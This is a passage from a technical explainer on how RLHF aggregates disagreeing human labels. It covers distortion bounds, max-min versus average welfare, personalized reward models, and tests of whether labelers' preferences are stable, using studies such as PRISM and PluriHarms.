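Response c is the best by far. Response a is worth more than six times as much as b, and labelers who compare the two choose a 71% of the time. But labelers choose b over c slightly more often than they choose a over c. The majority prefers a to b but hardly ever picks either over c, so its preference has little effect on the comparisons with c, while the small minority almost always picks b over c.

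If c appears in the comparisons 200 times as often as a or b, the fitted rewards mostly reflect how each response does against c, and b gets a higher reward than a. This would do no harm if the policy could write c. But suppose the starting model writes a and b about equally often, and c so rarely that the limit on how far the policy can move from it keeps c out of reach. The policy then shifts nearly all its probability to b, and average welfare ends up about 6.5 times lower than if the policy wrote a.

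With β = 10 and a worth 0.1 to the majority, the same construction reduces average welfare by a factor of 500 with a minority of only one user in 5,000, although c must appear more than 20,000 times as often as the other responses. Many paraphrases of the same answer could produce such an imbalance even if the developer sampled every response equally often. Nash learning avoids this failure because it compares only the policies the limit allows, and a beats b among those. Its guarantee holds for any starting model and any limit.

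Developers usually penalize movement away from the starting model instead of setting a hard limit on it, but this makes little difference to the theory. A policy trained with a penalty is also the best one, by the method's own objective, among policies that move no further from the starting model. The Nash guarantee therefore still holds when the policy is compared with those policies.

Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the comparisons come from the starting model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) largely answered this question; Nika Haghtalab co-wrote both papers. It studied RLHF with reward clipping, which cuts off extreme fitted rewards before training the policy. Over a range of penalties the paper describes as representative, the method's distortion is β times B, up to constants and logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the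 logarithm of the ratio between how often a response appears in the comparisons and how often the starting model writes it. If no response is more than a thousand times as common in one as in the other, B can be about 7. If the two distributions match, distortion is of order β, the same growth rate as the floor.

This result makes RLHF look considerably better. The exponential losses come from comparing responses unlike the ones the model writes, and a developer can mostly avoid that by sampling both responses in each pair from the starting model. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss from a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. However, the result does not cover RLHF without clipping, and "order β" leaves a constant unspecified, while the Nash bound has an exact number.

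This also conflicts somewhat with the case for diverse candidates. The survey of five countries found that ordinary samples from a model seldom included answers with traditional values, so offering such answers means departing from the starting model's distribution. Because B is a logarithm, a moderate departure should add only a moderate amount to the worst-case loss of average welfare, and may be well worth it.

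The clipping result also requires the developer to draw the two responses in each pair independently of each other. Gölz and colleagues showed that when developers choose which responses to pair, standard RLHF's distortion can be arbitrarily large at any fixed β. They raise this concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. The leaderboard fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often. In theory, a top-ranked model could be far less useful on average than one below it, but the result doesn't show that this has happened in the actual rankings.

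### Losses on real and simulated ratings

These worst-case bounds assume a population constructed to make the method fail, so they are a poor guide to the loss on ordinary data. Measuring that loss requires people's actual utilities, which preference datasets don't contain. Brodkey and colleagues instead took 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, treated the rescaled ratings as utilities, and simulated one comparison per person. They then trained policies to choose among the coffees and measured welfare using the ratings of people left out of training.

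The simulated tasters always preferred the coffee they had rated higher. This corresponds to an infinite β, which makes the worst-case bound infinite. Nash learning still had an average distortion of 1.28 for whichever of six groups did worst in each run. One of those groups was the whole population, so its average distortion was at most 1.28.

The result looks less favorable when compared with random choice, since serving the four coffees with equal probability gave a worst-group distortion of 1.12. Nash learning raised welfare overall but lowered it for several subgroups. A method that Brodkey and colleagues designed to serve different groups differently lowered worst-group distortion to 1.08.

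A second experiment repeated the exercise with six answers to the question of why the sky is blue, which a language model rated while playing sixteen personas. Nash learning had a worst-group distortion of 1.36, random choice 1.74 and the group-aware method 1.07. With β at 4, where the floor for a whole population is 2.07, Nash learning's worst-group distortion was 1.27 for the coffees and 1.32 for the answers. Both experiments used simulated comparisons of small sets of options, and neither included standard RLHF, so they don't establish how much welfare a deployed chatbot loses.

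Brodkey and colleagues also proved a bound that helps explain the low numbers. It depends on how much welfare people would gain if each got their own favorite response instead of the best shared policy. If the best shared policy gives an average utility of 0.75 and individual favorites would give 0.8, Nash learning at β = 5 has a distortion of at most 1.11, well below 2.53. Distortion can be large only when people disagree about which response is best, and it approaches 1 when nearly everyone shares a favorite that the policy is free to choose.

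The ratio also depends on where the utility scale puts its zero. In the example of x and y, halving every utility and adding 0.5 moves them all into the upper half of the scale. If β is also doubled to 10, everyone makes exactly the same choices as before, but the averages become 0.6 and 0.544, so choosing y loses a factor of 1.10 instead of 2.27. To interpret a distortion figure, a developer therefore has to decide what a response with zero utility would look like.

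Average welfare also doesn't show who loses. Choosing y over x lowers the welfare of each minority member by one point and raises that of each majority member by 0.11. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) calculate a policy's effect on each participant separately in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. Their method assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response, and it requires an estimate of each person's weights.

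## Choosing the objective and keeping labelers' differences in the model

A developer who pools all labelers' comparisons is settling their disagreements by Borda count, often without meaning to. To choose a rule deliberately, the developer has to decide what the labelers are there to contribute and how to weigh one group's welfare against another's. Most methods for acting on that choice need some record of who gave which label, and all of them assume that labelers answer honestly.

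### What the labels are for

In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne argues that the right way to treat disagreement among labelers depends on which of three roles they have. Under extension, labelers apply the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. Under evidence, they help the designers learn a fact or the views of a community. Under authority, their verdict binds the company to some degree because of who they are, much as citizens accept the verdict of a randomly selected jury.

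Coyne recommends a role for each of several tasks, and the meaning of a split vote follows from the role:

| Question | Recommended role | What a split vote means |
|---|---|---|
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | Some labelers are wrong |
| Is it offensive to repeat an offensive word from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | The community is divided |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | The public's representatives disagree and need a fair way to decide |
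| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extension, sometimes with evidence about users | Some labelers have misjudged what the designers want |

When labelers disagree because some of them are wrong, dropping unreliable labelers and keeping only the majority's answer makes sense, since independent mistakes tend to cancel out in a vote. But if they disagree because the community is divided, this does harm by making the majority look larger than it is. Coyne recommends then keeping the percentage of labelers who gave each answer, and not screening labelers by how often they agree with each other or with the designers.

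OpenAI mostly followed the extension model when it built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the system to their own preferences, and they tended to reject labelers who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. In the same year, an Anthropic team let labelers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. Coyne classes this approach as evidence. Either policy can be reasonable, but a company goes wrong when it uses the methods of one role for the purposes of another, for example by measuring community standards of offensiveness with labelers it selected for agreeing with its staff.

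Vague instructions cause a related problem. InstructGPT's labelers had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which left unclear whether to apply company policy, their own standards or the public's. Coyne suggests that such confusion may partly explain why labelers agree so little. He proposes collecting separate labels for separate qualities, each with its own rules for selecting labelers and combining their answers. The company would still have to decide how much each quality should count in the final reward.

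### Average welfare or the worst-off group

None of the students in the college-aid example is mistaken about what they want, so the developer has to trade one group's benefit against another's. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose an egalitarian alternative to average welfare, choosing the policy that is best for whichever group it serves worst:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{g} \; \mathbb{E}\,[u_g(x,y)] \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

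Here u_g is the utility function of group g. Grant information was worth 10 to the low-income 20%, and other content was worth 1 to everyone else. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the objectives give very different policies:

| Objective | How often the policy gives grant information | Utility to the 80% | Utility to the 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward | Never | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
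| Average welfare | Always | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Max-min | 1 time in 11 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Low-income students do far better here under average welfare than under max-min, even though people often think of max-min as the rule that protects minorities. Max-min stops at one answer in eleven because both groups then get the same utility, and any further increase would make the high-income students the worst-off group. Max-min doesn't depend on group size, so the policy would be the same whether low-income students made up 1% of users or 90%.

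To apply the rule, the developer has to know which labels came from the same person, though not which group that person belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues begin with a fixed number of reward models. They assign each labeler to the model that best predicts that labeler's choices, retrain each model on its assigned labelers, and repeat until the assignments stop changing. At each step of policy training, they find the group with the lowest expected reward and update the policy to increase that reward. Any group that looks badly off gains influence, so the method depends on labelers reporting honestly.

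GPT-4 simulated 60 labelers from two groups, and the procedure had sorted all of them correctly after four rounds. On data with ten majority labelers for each minority one, a pooled reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices but only 42% of the minority's, worse than guessing. Policies trained on such lopsided data won only 45–46% of comparisons against the starting model by the minority's standards. Max-min policies won between 54% and 60% for every group.

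But much of that advantage may come from balanced data. The labelers in the max-min runs were evenly split between the groups, and a pooled reward trained on an even split also beat the starting model for every group, winning 52–56% of comparisons. GPT-4 judged all of these comparisons, using only 50 prompts.

### Where zero lies

Shirali and colleagues raise a deeper objection to max-min. Adding a constant to all of a group's utilities doesn't change the group's labels, but it can change which group counts as worst off.

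Suppose we add 1 to both utilities of the high-income students, so that grant information is worth 1 to them and other content is worth 2. They make the same choices as before, but max-min now gives grant information 18% of the time instead of 9%. If we instead add 10, it always gives grant information, and if we subtract 1, it never does. Separately trained reward models have arbitrary zero points like these, and the labels don't determine which are right.

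Average welfare doesn't have this problem because adding a constant to a group's utilities raises the average of every response equally. Shirali and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, only affine rules avoid it. An affine rule multiplies each group's utility by a fixed weight, adds up the results and may add a constant. Any other rule can rank responses differently for two sets of utilities that fit the labels equally well. This rules out max-min and Nash social welfare, which multiplies people's utilities. Equal weights are the natural choice among affine rules, but the researchers accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

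A developer can still use max-min by choosing a zero point for each group's reward. One option is to measure each group's gain over the starting model. But if there are only two responses and two groups that disagree about which is better, the policy would stay at its starting point, because any change makes one group worse off. A different baseline, such as a minimum acceptable level of service, would need a justification from outside the data.

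Average welfare still needs a common unit of utility, which the Bradley-Terry model takes from how consistently people choose. A student whose true utility gap between two responses is 1 would pick the better one 73% of the time. If the student clicks at random on two questions in five, that falls to 64%, and the fitted gap is only 0.57. Someone who cares just as much but is less attentive therefore has less influence on the average.

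### Predicting a spread of scores

Many developers have only anonymous labels, which cannot reveal the groups at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning to detect disagreement in such data. The reward model outputs a range of utilities for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the range is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation s. For each comparison in which a labeler chose a over b, training minimizes

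$$-\log \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a)-\mu(b)}{\sqrt{s(a)^2+s(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The expression inside the logarithm is the chance that a random draw from a's curve exceeds a random draw from b's.

Win rates carry information about the width of each curve. If a's mean is 1 above b's and both standard deviations are 0.5, a should win 92% of the time, but if a's standard deviation rises to 2, that falls to 69%. A response gets a wide curve when it surprisingly often loses to weak rivals and beats strong ones. In the simulation with responses numbered from 0 to 1, the method gave wide curves to the responses above 0.8, the ones labelers disagreed about.

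A second version, called categorical, replaces the bell curve with a probability for each value on a fixed list of utilities. For either version, Siththaranjan and colleagues measure how much of the variation in utility the response itself explains:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu(a)] + \mathbb{E}[s(a)^2]}$$

The variance and the expectation run over all the responses. An r² of 1 means that hidden context has no effect, and lower values mean that it matters more. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, r² fell sharply when the researchers combined the two kinds of label:

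| Training labels | r², bell curve | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

The method therefore found a conflict that no one had marked in the training data. But the score 0.53 appears twice, once for labels with a single objective and once for the mixture, so it means little without a baseline from the same version of the method. A low r² also doesn't identify the cause, because different tastes, random clicking and deliberate misreporting can all widen the curves. A developer would have to read the flagged responses to tell which one was responsible.

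A developer can also use the range to make the model more cautious, by rewarding each response according to a low percentile of its range instead of the mean. In Siththaranjan and colleagues' tests, this made the reward model considerably less likely to prefer harmful answers when given trick prompts, with little or no loss of accuracy in judging helpfulness. A helpful but harmful answer gets a high utility under one objective and a low one under the other, so using a low percentile reduces its reward.

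The same caution would hurt the low-income students. Even if the model somehow learned the correct means and standard deviations, grant information would have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 4, against 0.8 and 0.4 for other content. At the first percentile of normal distributions with these values, grant information scores about −7.3 and other content about −0.1. Avoiding divisive responses is sensible when people disagree about harm, but it also penalizes anything that matters a lot to a few people.

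### Linking two labels from the same person

If we know which pairs of labels came from the same person, we can estimate how much labelers differ, even without knowing who each person is. Unlinked labels don't allow this. Suppose again that labelers chose response A in 80 of 100 comparisons. If every labeler is 80% likely to choose A, someone who answers twice will choose it both times 64% of the time. If 80 labelers firmly prefer A and 20 firmly prefer B, 80% of them will choose A both times. Let p be a person's chance of choosing A. The variance of p across the population equals the share of people who choose A twice, minus the square of the share who choose A in a single comparison. This variance is zero in the first population and 0.16 in the second.

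Shirali and colleagues use this to correct DPO. They train an additional model on pairs of answers from the same person, usually to two different questions, and use it to estimate how often someone would give the same answer to a repeated question. From that they estimate how much the utility gap Δ between two responses varies across people. The corrected win rate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\Delta)] \;\approx\; \sigma(\bar\Delta) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}(\Delta)$$

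where σ is the logistic function, σ″ is its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, and Δ̄ is the average gap. Standard DPO keeps only the first term. For example, suppose half of all people have a gap of 0 and the other half a gap of 2. The true win rate is 69.0%, the first term alone gives 73.1%, and the corrected formula gives 68.6%. From a 69.0% win rate, standard DPO would infer an average gap of 0.80 instead of 1.

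This data is easy to collect, since a platform that pays its labelers usually knows which answers came from the same account. In a small simulation, the correction moved the trained policy closer to the one with the highest average welfare, and a stronger correction than the theory recommends worked better still. But the formula is an approximation for moderate disagreement. In the college-aid example with noisy students, even with the correct average and variance, it predicts that grant information wins minus 16% of comparisons, when the true figure is 42%. The formula is therefore least reliable when a small group has very strong preferences, which is also when a correction would matter most.

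One method recovers the average utility gap between two responses exactly, but it needs much more data. The developer has a panel with one representative of every type of user judge each comparison, and keeps only the unanimous verdicts. If each panelist follows the Bradley-Terry model and answers independently, the odds that a unanimous verdict favors one response over the other are the product of the panelists' individual odds. The logarithm of that product is the sum of their utility gaps, which is the average gap times the number of panelists.

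In a panel of four high-income students and one low-income student, the utility gaps in favor of grant information are −1, −1, −1, −1 and 10, which add up to 6. When the panel is unanimous, it therefore favors grant information by odds of e⁶, or about 403 to 1. Dividing the logarithm of those odds by five gives 1.2, the exact difference in average utility. But the panel will be unanimous only about once in 190 comparisons, because all four high-income students have to choose against their own preference.

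Shirali and colleagues proved that this waste is hard to avoid. With more than three types of user, any loss function that trains the policy directly and reliably finds the one with the highest average welfare must ignore every comparison on which the panel disagreed. (The theorem covers losses that depend on the prompt and the responses only through the trained and starting policies.)

The researchers tested the method on Llama-3-8B, an open language model, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The policy's agreement with the true average reward rose from 67.4% to 71.7%, and a separate reward model's agreement rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. To build the training set, they resampled the simulated users' votes on each comparison until all three agreed. A company would have to pay for those repeated votes. The method also needs labelers to make occasional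 honest mistakes, since people with opposed tastes who never made one would never be unanimous. One panelist who always dissented on purpose would leave the developer with no data.

### A reward for each person

A less wasteful method is to fit a separate reward to each type of user, average the rewards, relabel the comparisons with that average, and then run DPO. Shirali and colleagues recommend this when feasible. It requires extra training and storage for every type, and enough labels from each.

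Low-rank reward models reduce the number of labels needed per person by assuming that everyone's tastes are mixtures of a few shared ones. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, write person i's reward as

$$r_i(x,y) \;=\; w_{i1}R_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{iB}R_B(x,y)$$

The functions R₁ to R_B are the same for everybody, and the developer trains them on all labelers' comparisons. One might end up rewarding detail and another brevity, although nobody specifies this in advance. Each person's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For a new user, the developer keeps the shared functions fixed and estimates only the weights, so a handful of comparisons can be enough.

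Bose and colleagues tested this on PRISM, with 643 people for training and another 643 as new users, each supplying fewer than four labeled examples on average. A pooled reward predicted 61% of the new users' choices on other prompts, and the low-rank model predicted 71%. The gains were smaller for 40 workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. With 100 examples from each training worker, the low-rank model predicted 66.2% of new workers' choices and the pooled reward predicted 60.0%. With 150 examples each, the gap shrank, with the low-rank model at 66.7% and the pooled reward at 64.3%.

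*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) applies the same principle inside the reward model, combining a shared matrix of adjustments with a smaller one for each person. These approaches usually treat a person's estimated weights as exact, regardless of how many labels support them. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) calls this unreliable and proposes estimating a probability distribution over the weights instead.

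A simpler method is to put a user's past comparisons into the reward model's prompt and have the model infer the user's preferences, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, found that models trained this way make little use of which response the user preferred. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the user's history, which should describe a person with opposite tastes, but 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same.

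On one dataset, including the history raised the models' accuracy on the training examples from 48% to 97%, but accuracy on new examples reached only 53%, barely better than guessing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the models relied on shortcuts, such as which questions the user had asked before. Their own method uses each past comparison to slightly adjust the reward model's internal weights, toward the chosen response and away from the rejected one. With this method, swapping the labels changed 78% of predictions, and accuracy on new examples rose to 75%. On two other datasets, accuracy reached only 61% and 64%. All the users were simulated, and the reward models were small, with about half a billion and one billion parameters.

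A developer who relies on standard reward model benchmarks might not notice either the failure or the improvement. According to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), these benchmarks mostly measure general qualities such as correctness and helpfulness, and overlook how preferences vary between users.

Personal rewards make the choice between average welfare and max-min less pressing, since a low-income student can get grant information without others having to see it. A company may still want one policy for everyone on questions of fact or safety, and it would then face that choice when combining the personal rewards. If a reward shapes only the labeler's own assistant, personalization also means that a false answer mostly hurts the person who gave it. But paid labelers seldom use the model they help train, and their answers also shape the shared functions on which everyone else's reward depends.

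### Response time as a sign of intensity

Comparisons hardly distinguish strong preferences from very strong ones, so some researchers also use how quickly people choose. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of quick decisions. In this model, a person's leaning fluctuates randomly while drifting toward the better option, and the person answers when it reaches a threshold. The drift is faster when the utility gap between the options is larger.

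Let z be +1 when the person picks the second response and −1 when they pick the first, and let t be the time they take. With suitable units, the model gives

$$\text{utility gap} \;=\; \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[z]}{\mathbb{E}[t]}$$

Raising the gap from 5 to 10 barely changes people's choices, but it halves the average response time.

Sun and colleagues use this signal to help a model adapt to a person unlike anyone in its training data, given a short list of that person's past choices. They proved that a simple one-layer transformer given only the choices will mispredict some new people's preferences, however many examples it gets. The proof covers only that particular network, though they describe the failure as a basic limit of binary labels. Under their assumptions, where a person's utility is a weighted sum of known features, ordinary logistic regression on enough of one person's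 choices would recover the weights.

In simulations with GPT-2, a small, early language model, adding response times still raised accuracy on people unlike the training population from 69% to 88%. In data from 42 volunteers who chose between pairs of snacks, accuracy for new people rose from 63% to 71% with 16 past choices per prediction.

Choosing a snack takes a few seconds, but comparing two long answers mostly involves reading, so response times in RLHF would partly reflect the length of the text. The theory also averages over several people of the same type answering the same question, and few datasets include such repeated answers. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that response times may be hard to measure reliably. Response times are also easy to distort. A labeler who always picks the shorter response without reading either one would appear to have a strong preference for brevity.

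## Checking whether labels express stable preferences

Fitting a separate reward to each labeler or group of labelers makes sense only if people have lasting preferences. Survey researchers have doubted whether their respondents do since 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many RLHF labels similarly reflect no lasting preference, and that developers should identify these before deciding how to combine labels.

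Two labelers who disagree may have no lasting difference in values. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rescored 250 texts for subjectivity. Their new scores correlated with each other at 0.68, which was higher than either annotator's correlation with their own first scores. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) lists other sources of disagreement that have little to do with values, including ambiguous texts, unclear instructions and mistakes.

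Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, take nearly the opposite view, that most disagreement comes from individual taste. They found conflicting preferences in 39% of the response pairs in one dataset and 24% in another. When they sorted samples of these conflicts by cause, response length contributed to about four in ten, while errors in the responses contributed to 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. But they compared different labelers with each other, not the same labeler at different times, so their results don't show whether someone who chose a shorter answer once generally prefers short answers.

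### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues divide answers into four categories. Their examples come from PRISM, where some people happened to rate exactly the same response more than once, on a scale from 1 to 100:

| Category | Response and the scores one person gave it | Advised handling |
|---|---|---|
| No real opinion (a non-attitude) | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
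| A preference made up on the spot (a constructed preference) | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| A fault of the question or the rating process (a measurement artifact) | A response that only repeated the user's prompt: 47 and 1 | Fix the question or screen the labelers |
| A genuine preference | A chatbot agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | Train on it, with methods that preserve disagreement |

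A constructed preference still carries some information. The answer about Kanye West can seem balanced or evasive, and the score depends on which impression comes to the labeler first. Nobody could have a reason to rate the greeting at both 10 and 100. The person who gave the repeated prompt a 47 probably hadn't read it. Ghafouri and colleagues classified only labelers' answers that had changed, so even the example of a genuine preference is inconsistent. They think this person cared about the question but hadn't settled on a view.

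### What each check can detect

The simplest check is to ask a labeler the same question again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session, so that the labeler can't just remember the earlier answer. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. For 10,000 labels at 50 cents each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a bill of $5,000.

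Giving labelers a few comparisons twice can reveal a problem across a whole dataset, but it can't reliably judge individuals. Someone choosing at random between two responses will match their earlier choice half the time. Suppose a developer gives each labeler 20 repeats and drops anyone who matches on fewer than 14. About 6% of labelers who choose at random would still pass, and only about 53% of those who match 68% of the time, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, would pass.

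Labelers may change an answer because they have become better at the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labeled techniques of social influence before and after a long labeling job. Agreement between each person's two sets of labels averaged only 0.44 (0.51 for experts and 0.39 for non-experts), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper points out that perfect agreement would have meant that nobody had become more competent.

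Rewording a question tests whether a labeler's answer depends on the wording. In one experiment, people chose differently when they read about a 90% survival rate than a 10% mortality rate. A labeler whose answers shift like this is probably reacting to whatever the wording brings to mind. The two versions have to mean the same thing, so asking whether a response is "accurate" and then whether it is "accurate and complete" doesn't work, because the second question adds a criterion. The developer also needs to repeat some questions exactly for comparison, because a labeler who answers at random will fail a rewording check too.

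Swapping the order of the two responses catches labelers who favor a position on the screen. Someone who always clicks the left-hand response passes every repeat check that keeps the same order but fails every one that reverses it. People may not notice that they do this. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an old experiment with four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and none of them mentioned position as a reason. But a labeler who always picks the longer response, without reading either, would pass all three checks.

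Labelers who understand the criterion differently will also pass this check. One may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may apply their own meaning every time. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw some pairs again in reverse order, none of their ratings changed by more than one point. Yet agreement between annotators about similarity of meaning was only 0.33, so instability doesn't seem to explain much of their disagreement.

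Ghafouri and colleagues suggest using differential item functioning to test whether groups interpret a criterion the same way. This method compares people from different groups who give similar ratings overall, to find items that they rate differently. Suppose two groups find most responses equally helpful, but one gives much higher scores to comforting responses. The groups may understand "helpful" differently, in which case the developer should rewrite the instructions. Or they may share a definition but disagree about whether comfort helps people, which is a difference in values. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right, so Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing 10 to 20 labelers in projects that can afford it.

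Asking labelers to justify each choice doesn't reliably show whether their preferences are stable. Wu had 50 people compare responses and explain their choices, but four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps, and some confidently defended the response they had rejected. This suggests that people can invent reasons afterward, but it doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary, since they may have forgotten the details of two unfamiliar texts or trusted the page.

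Accuracy on pairs of responses, the usual test of a reward model, doesn't reveal much either. When Wu randomly reversed 10% of the training labels in HH-RLHF, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points.

### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues tried their approach on two existing datasets that weren't designed for it. In PRISM, they looked for cases where one person's scores for similar content differed by at least 15 points. They narrowed 136 such pairs to 44 in which the prompt, response and model were identical. The scores in these pairs differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90.

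Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 (32%) as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The non-attitudes included all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges. They consider this evidence that their categories are meaningful, but the reasoning is partly circular because they used a pair's type of content to decide whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about it.

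The 44 pairs don't show how common inconsistency is, since the sample left out everyone who gave the same score twice. The paper's broader inconsistency rates for PRISM also conflict, at 19.9% in one table and 54.9% in another. The higher rate may include people who gave different scores to different responses to the same prompt, which wouldn't be inconsistent.

Some of the 44 changes may also reflect how the ratings were collected rather than unstable preferences. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, explain that participants rated up to four models' responses to each opening prompt, using a slider that didn't show them the number. A participant could rate the same greeting lower beside a warmer one than beside a broken one. Ratings from 1 to 100 are also harder to reproduce than a choice between two responses, which is the more common RLHF label.

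### Harm ratings in PluriHarms

For the other dataset, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, from 0 to 100. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared ratings of seven pairs of similar prompts. They judged that the two prompts in three of the pairs asked for the same thing in different words. On these, people's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 cases (16.7%):

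| Subject of the two prompts | Average ratings | Ratings more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in a closed-source app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

For the app, many people changed their ratings a lot, but the changes canceled out and the averages barely moved. With enough raters, this kind of inconsistency does little harm. For the reactor, the changes mostly went the same way, so adding raters would not remove a 15-point difference caused by wording.

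Wording alone may not have caused the difference in ratings, though. One reactor prompt asked how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, and the other asked how to maximize power while suppressing automatic shutdowns. A rater could reasonably find one more troubling than the other. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and without exact repeats we can't tell how much ratings would have varied even with identical wording.

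In the other four pairs, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful, such as a more graphic description of animal abuse. People rated that prompt more than 15 points lower than the milder one in 31 of 392 cases (7.9%). Inattention may explain some of these reversals, although the dataset already excluded people who failed attention checks.

### The effect of removing inconsistent raters

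Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the most inconsistent PluriHarms raters flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by 13.2 points. These figures rest on a different measure of inconsistency. The researchers sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within every theme that had at least five prompts. They then divided this by the variation they would expect in a random set of the same person's ratings:

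$$\text{inconsistency}_{a,t} \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{ratings by person } a \text{ in theme } t)}{\mathbb{E}\,[\mathrm{Var}(\text{equally many random ratings by } a)]}$$

A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings vary as much within a theme as in a random selection. People with lower ratios tended to rate prompts as more harmful, with a correlation of −0.65. The more consistent half of the raters gave ratings 13.2 points higher on average.

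The 13.2-point gap is between the more consistent and less consistent halves of the raters, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points. To study classifications, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed the outcome for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. The reported 18.6% seems to come from adding these together, although a developer would apply only one of the two filters. The researchers also chose mostly borderline prompts, with 64% from the middle three of eleven harm levels, so a more ordinary set would probably show fewer changes.

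The measure is also questionable because it can score people as inconsistent for noticing differences between prompts. If two people rate five privacy prompts that get steadily worse, one might give 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the other 80, 85, 90, 95 and 100. They rank the prompts identically, but the first person's ratings have a variance of 800 and the second's have a variance of 50. If random sets of either person's ratings have a variance of 800, their ratios are 1 and 0.06. The person who uses the whole scale looks as if they were answering at random, and the one who considers everything harmful looks very consistent. Enough raters like these would produce the correlation between consistency and severity even if everyone's opinions were stable.

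### Who a filter removes

Filtering out some of the PluriHarms raters leaves a stricter set of ratings. This is an improvement if the removed raters were lenient because they answered carelessly. But if they honestly see less harm in these prompts, the filter has removed one side of a disagreement.

A developer should therefore compare the people a filter removes with the people it keeps. Ghafouri and colleagues checked group membership and found that demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in inconsistency. But the removed raters still differed sharply in opinion. Demographic balance doesn't guarantee a balance of opinions, since raters' traits alone explained only 2.3% of the variation in harm ratings in a study by Li and colleagues.

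Filters that score raters by how well they agree with others carry a more obvious risk, since they treat dissent as poor quality. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (2024) applied such a filter to two datasets of online comments. In a toxicity dataset, it removed 12 Republican-leaning raters, three Democratic-leaning ones and two independents. In a dataset of comments on cable news videos, it removed nine, eight and eight from the same groups. Agreement among the remaining Republican-leaning raters in the toxicity dataset rose from 0.19 to 0.31. This rise doesn't show whether the filter removed careless raters or raters with unusual views, since removing either would raise agreement.

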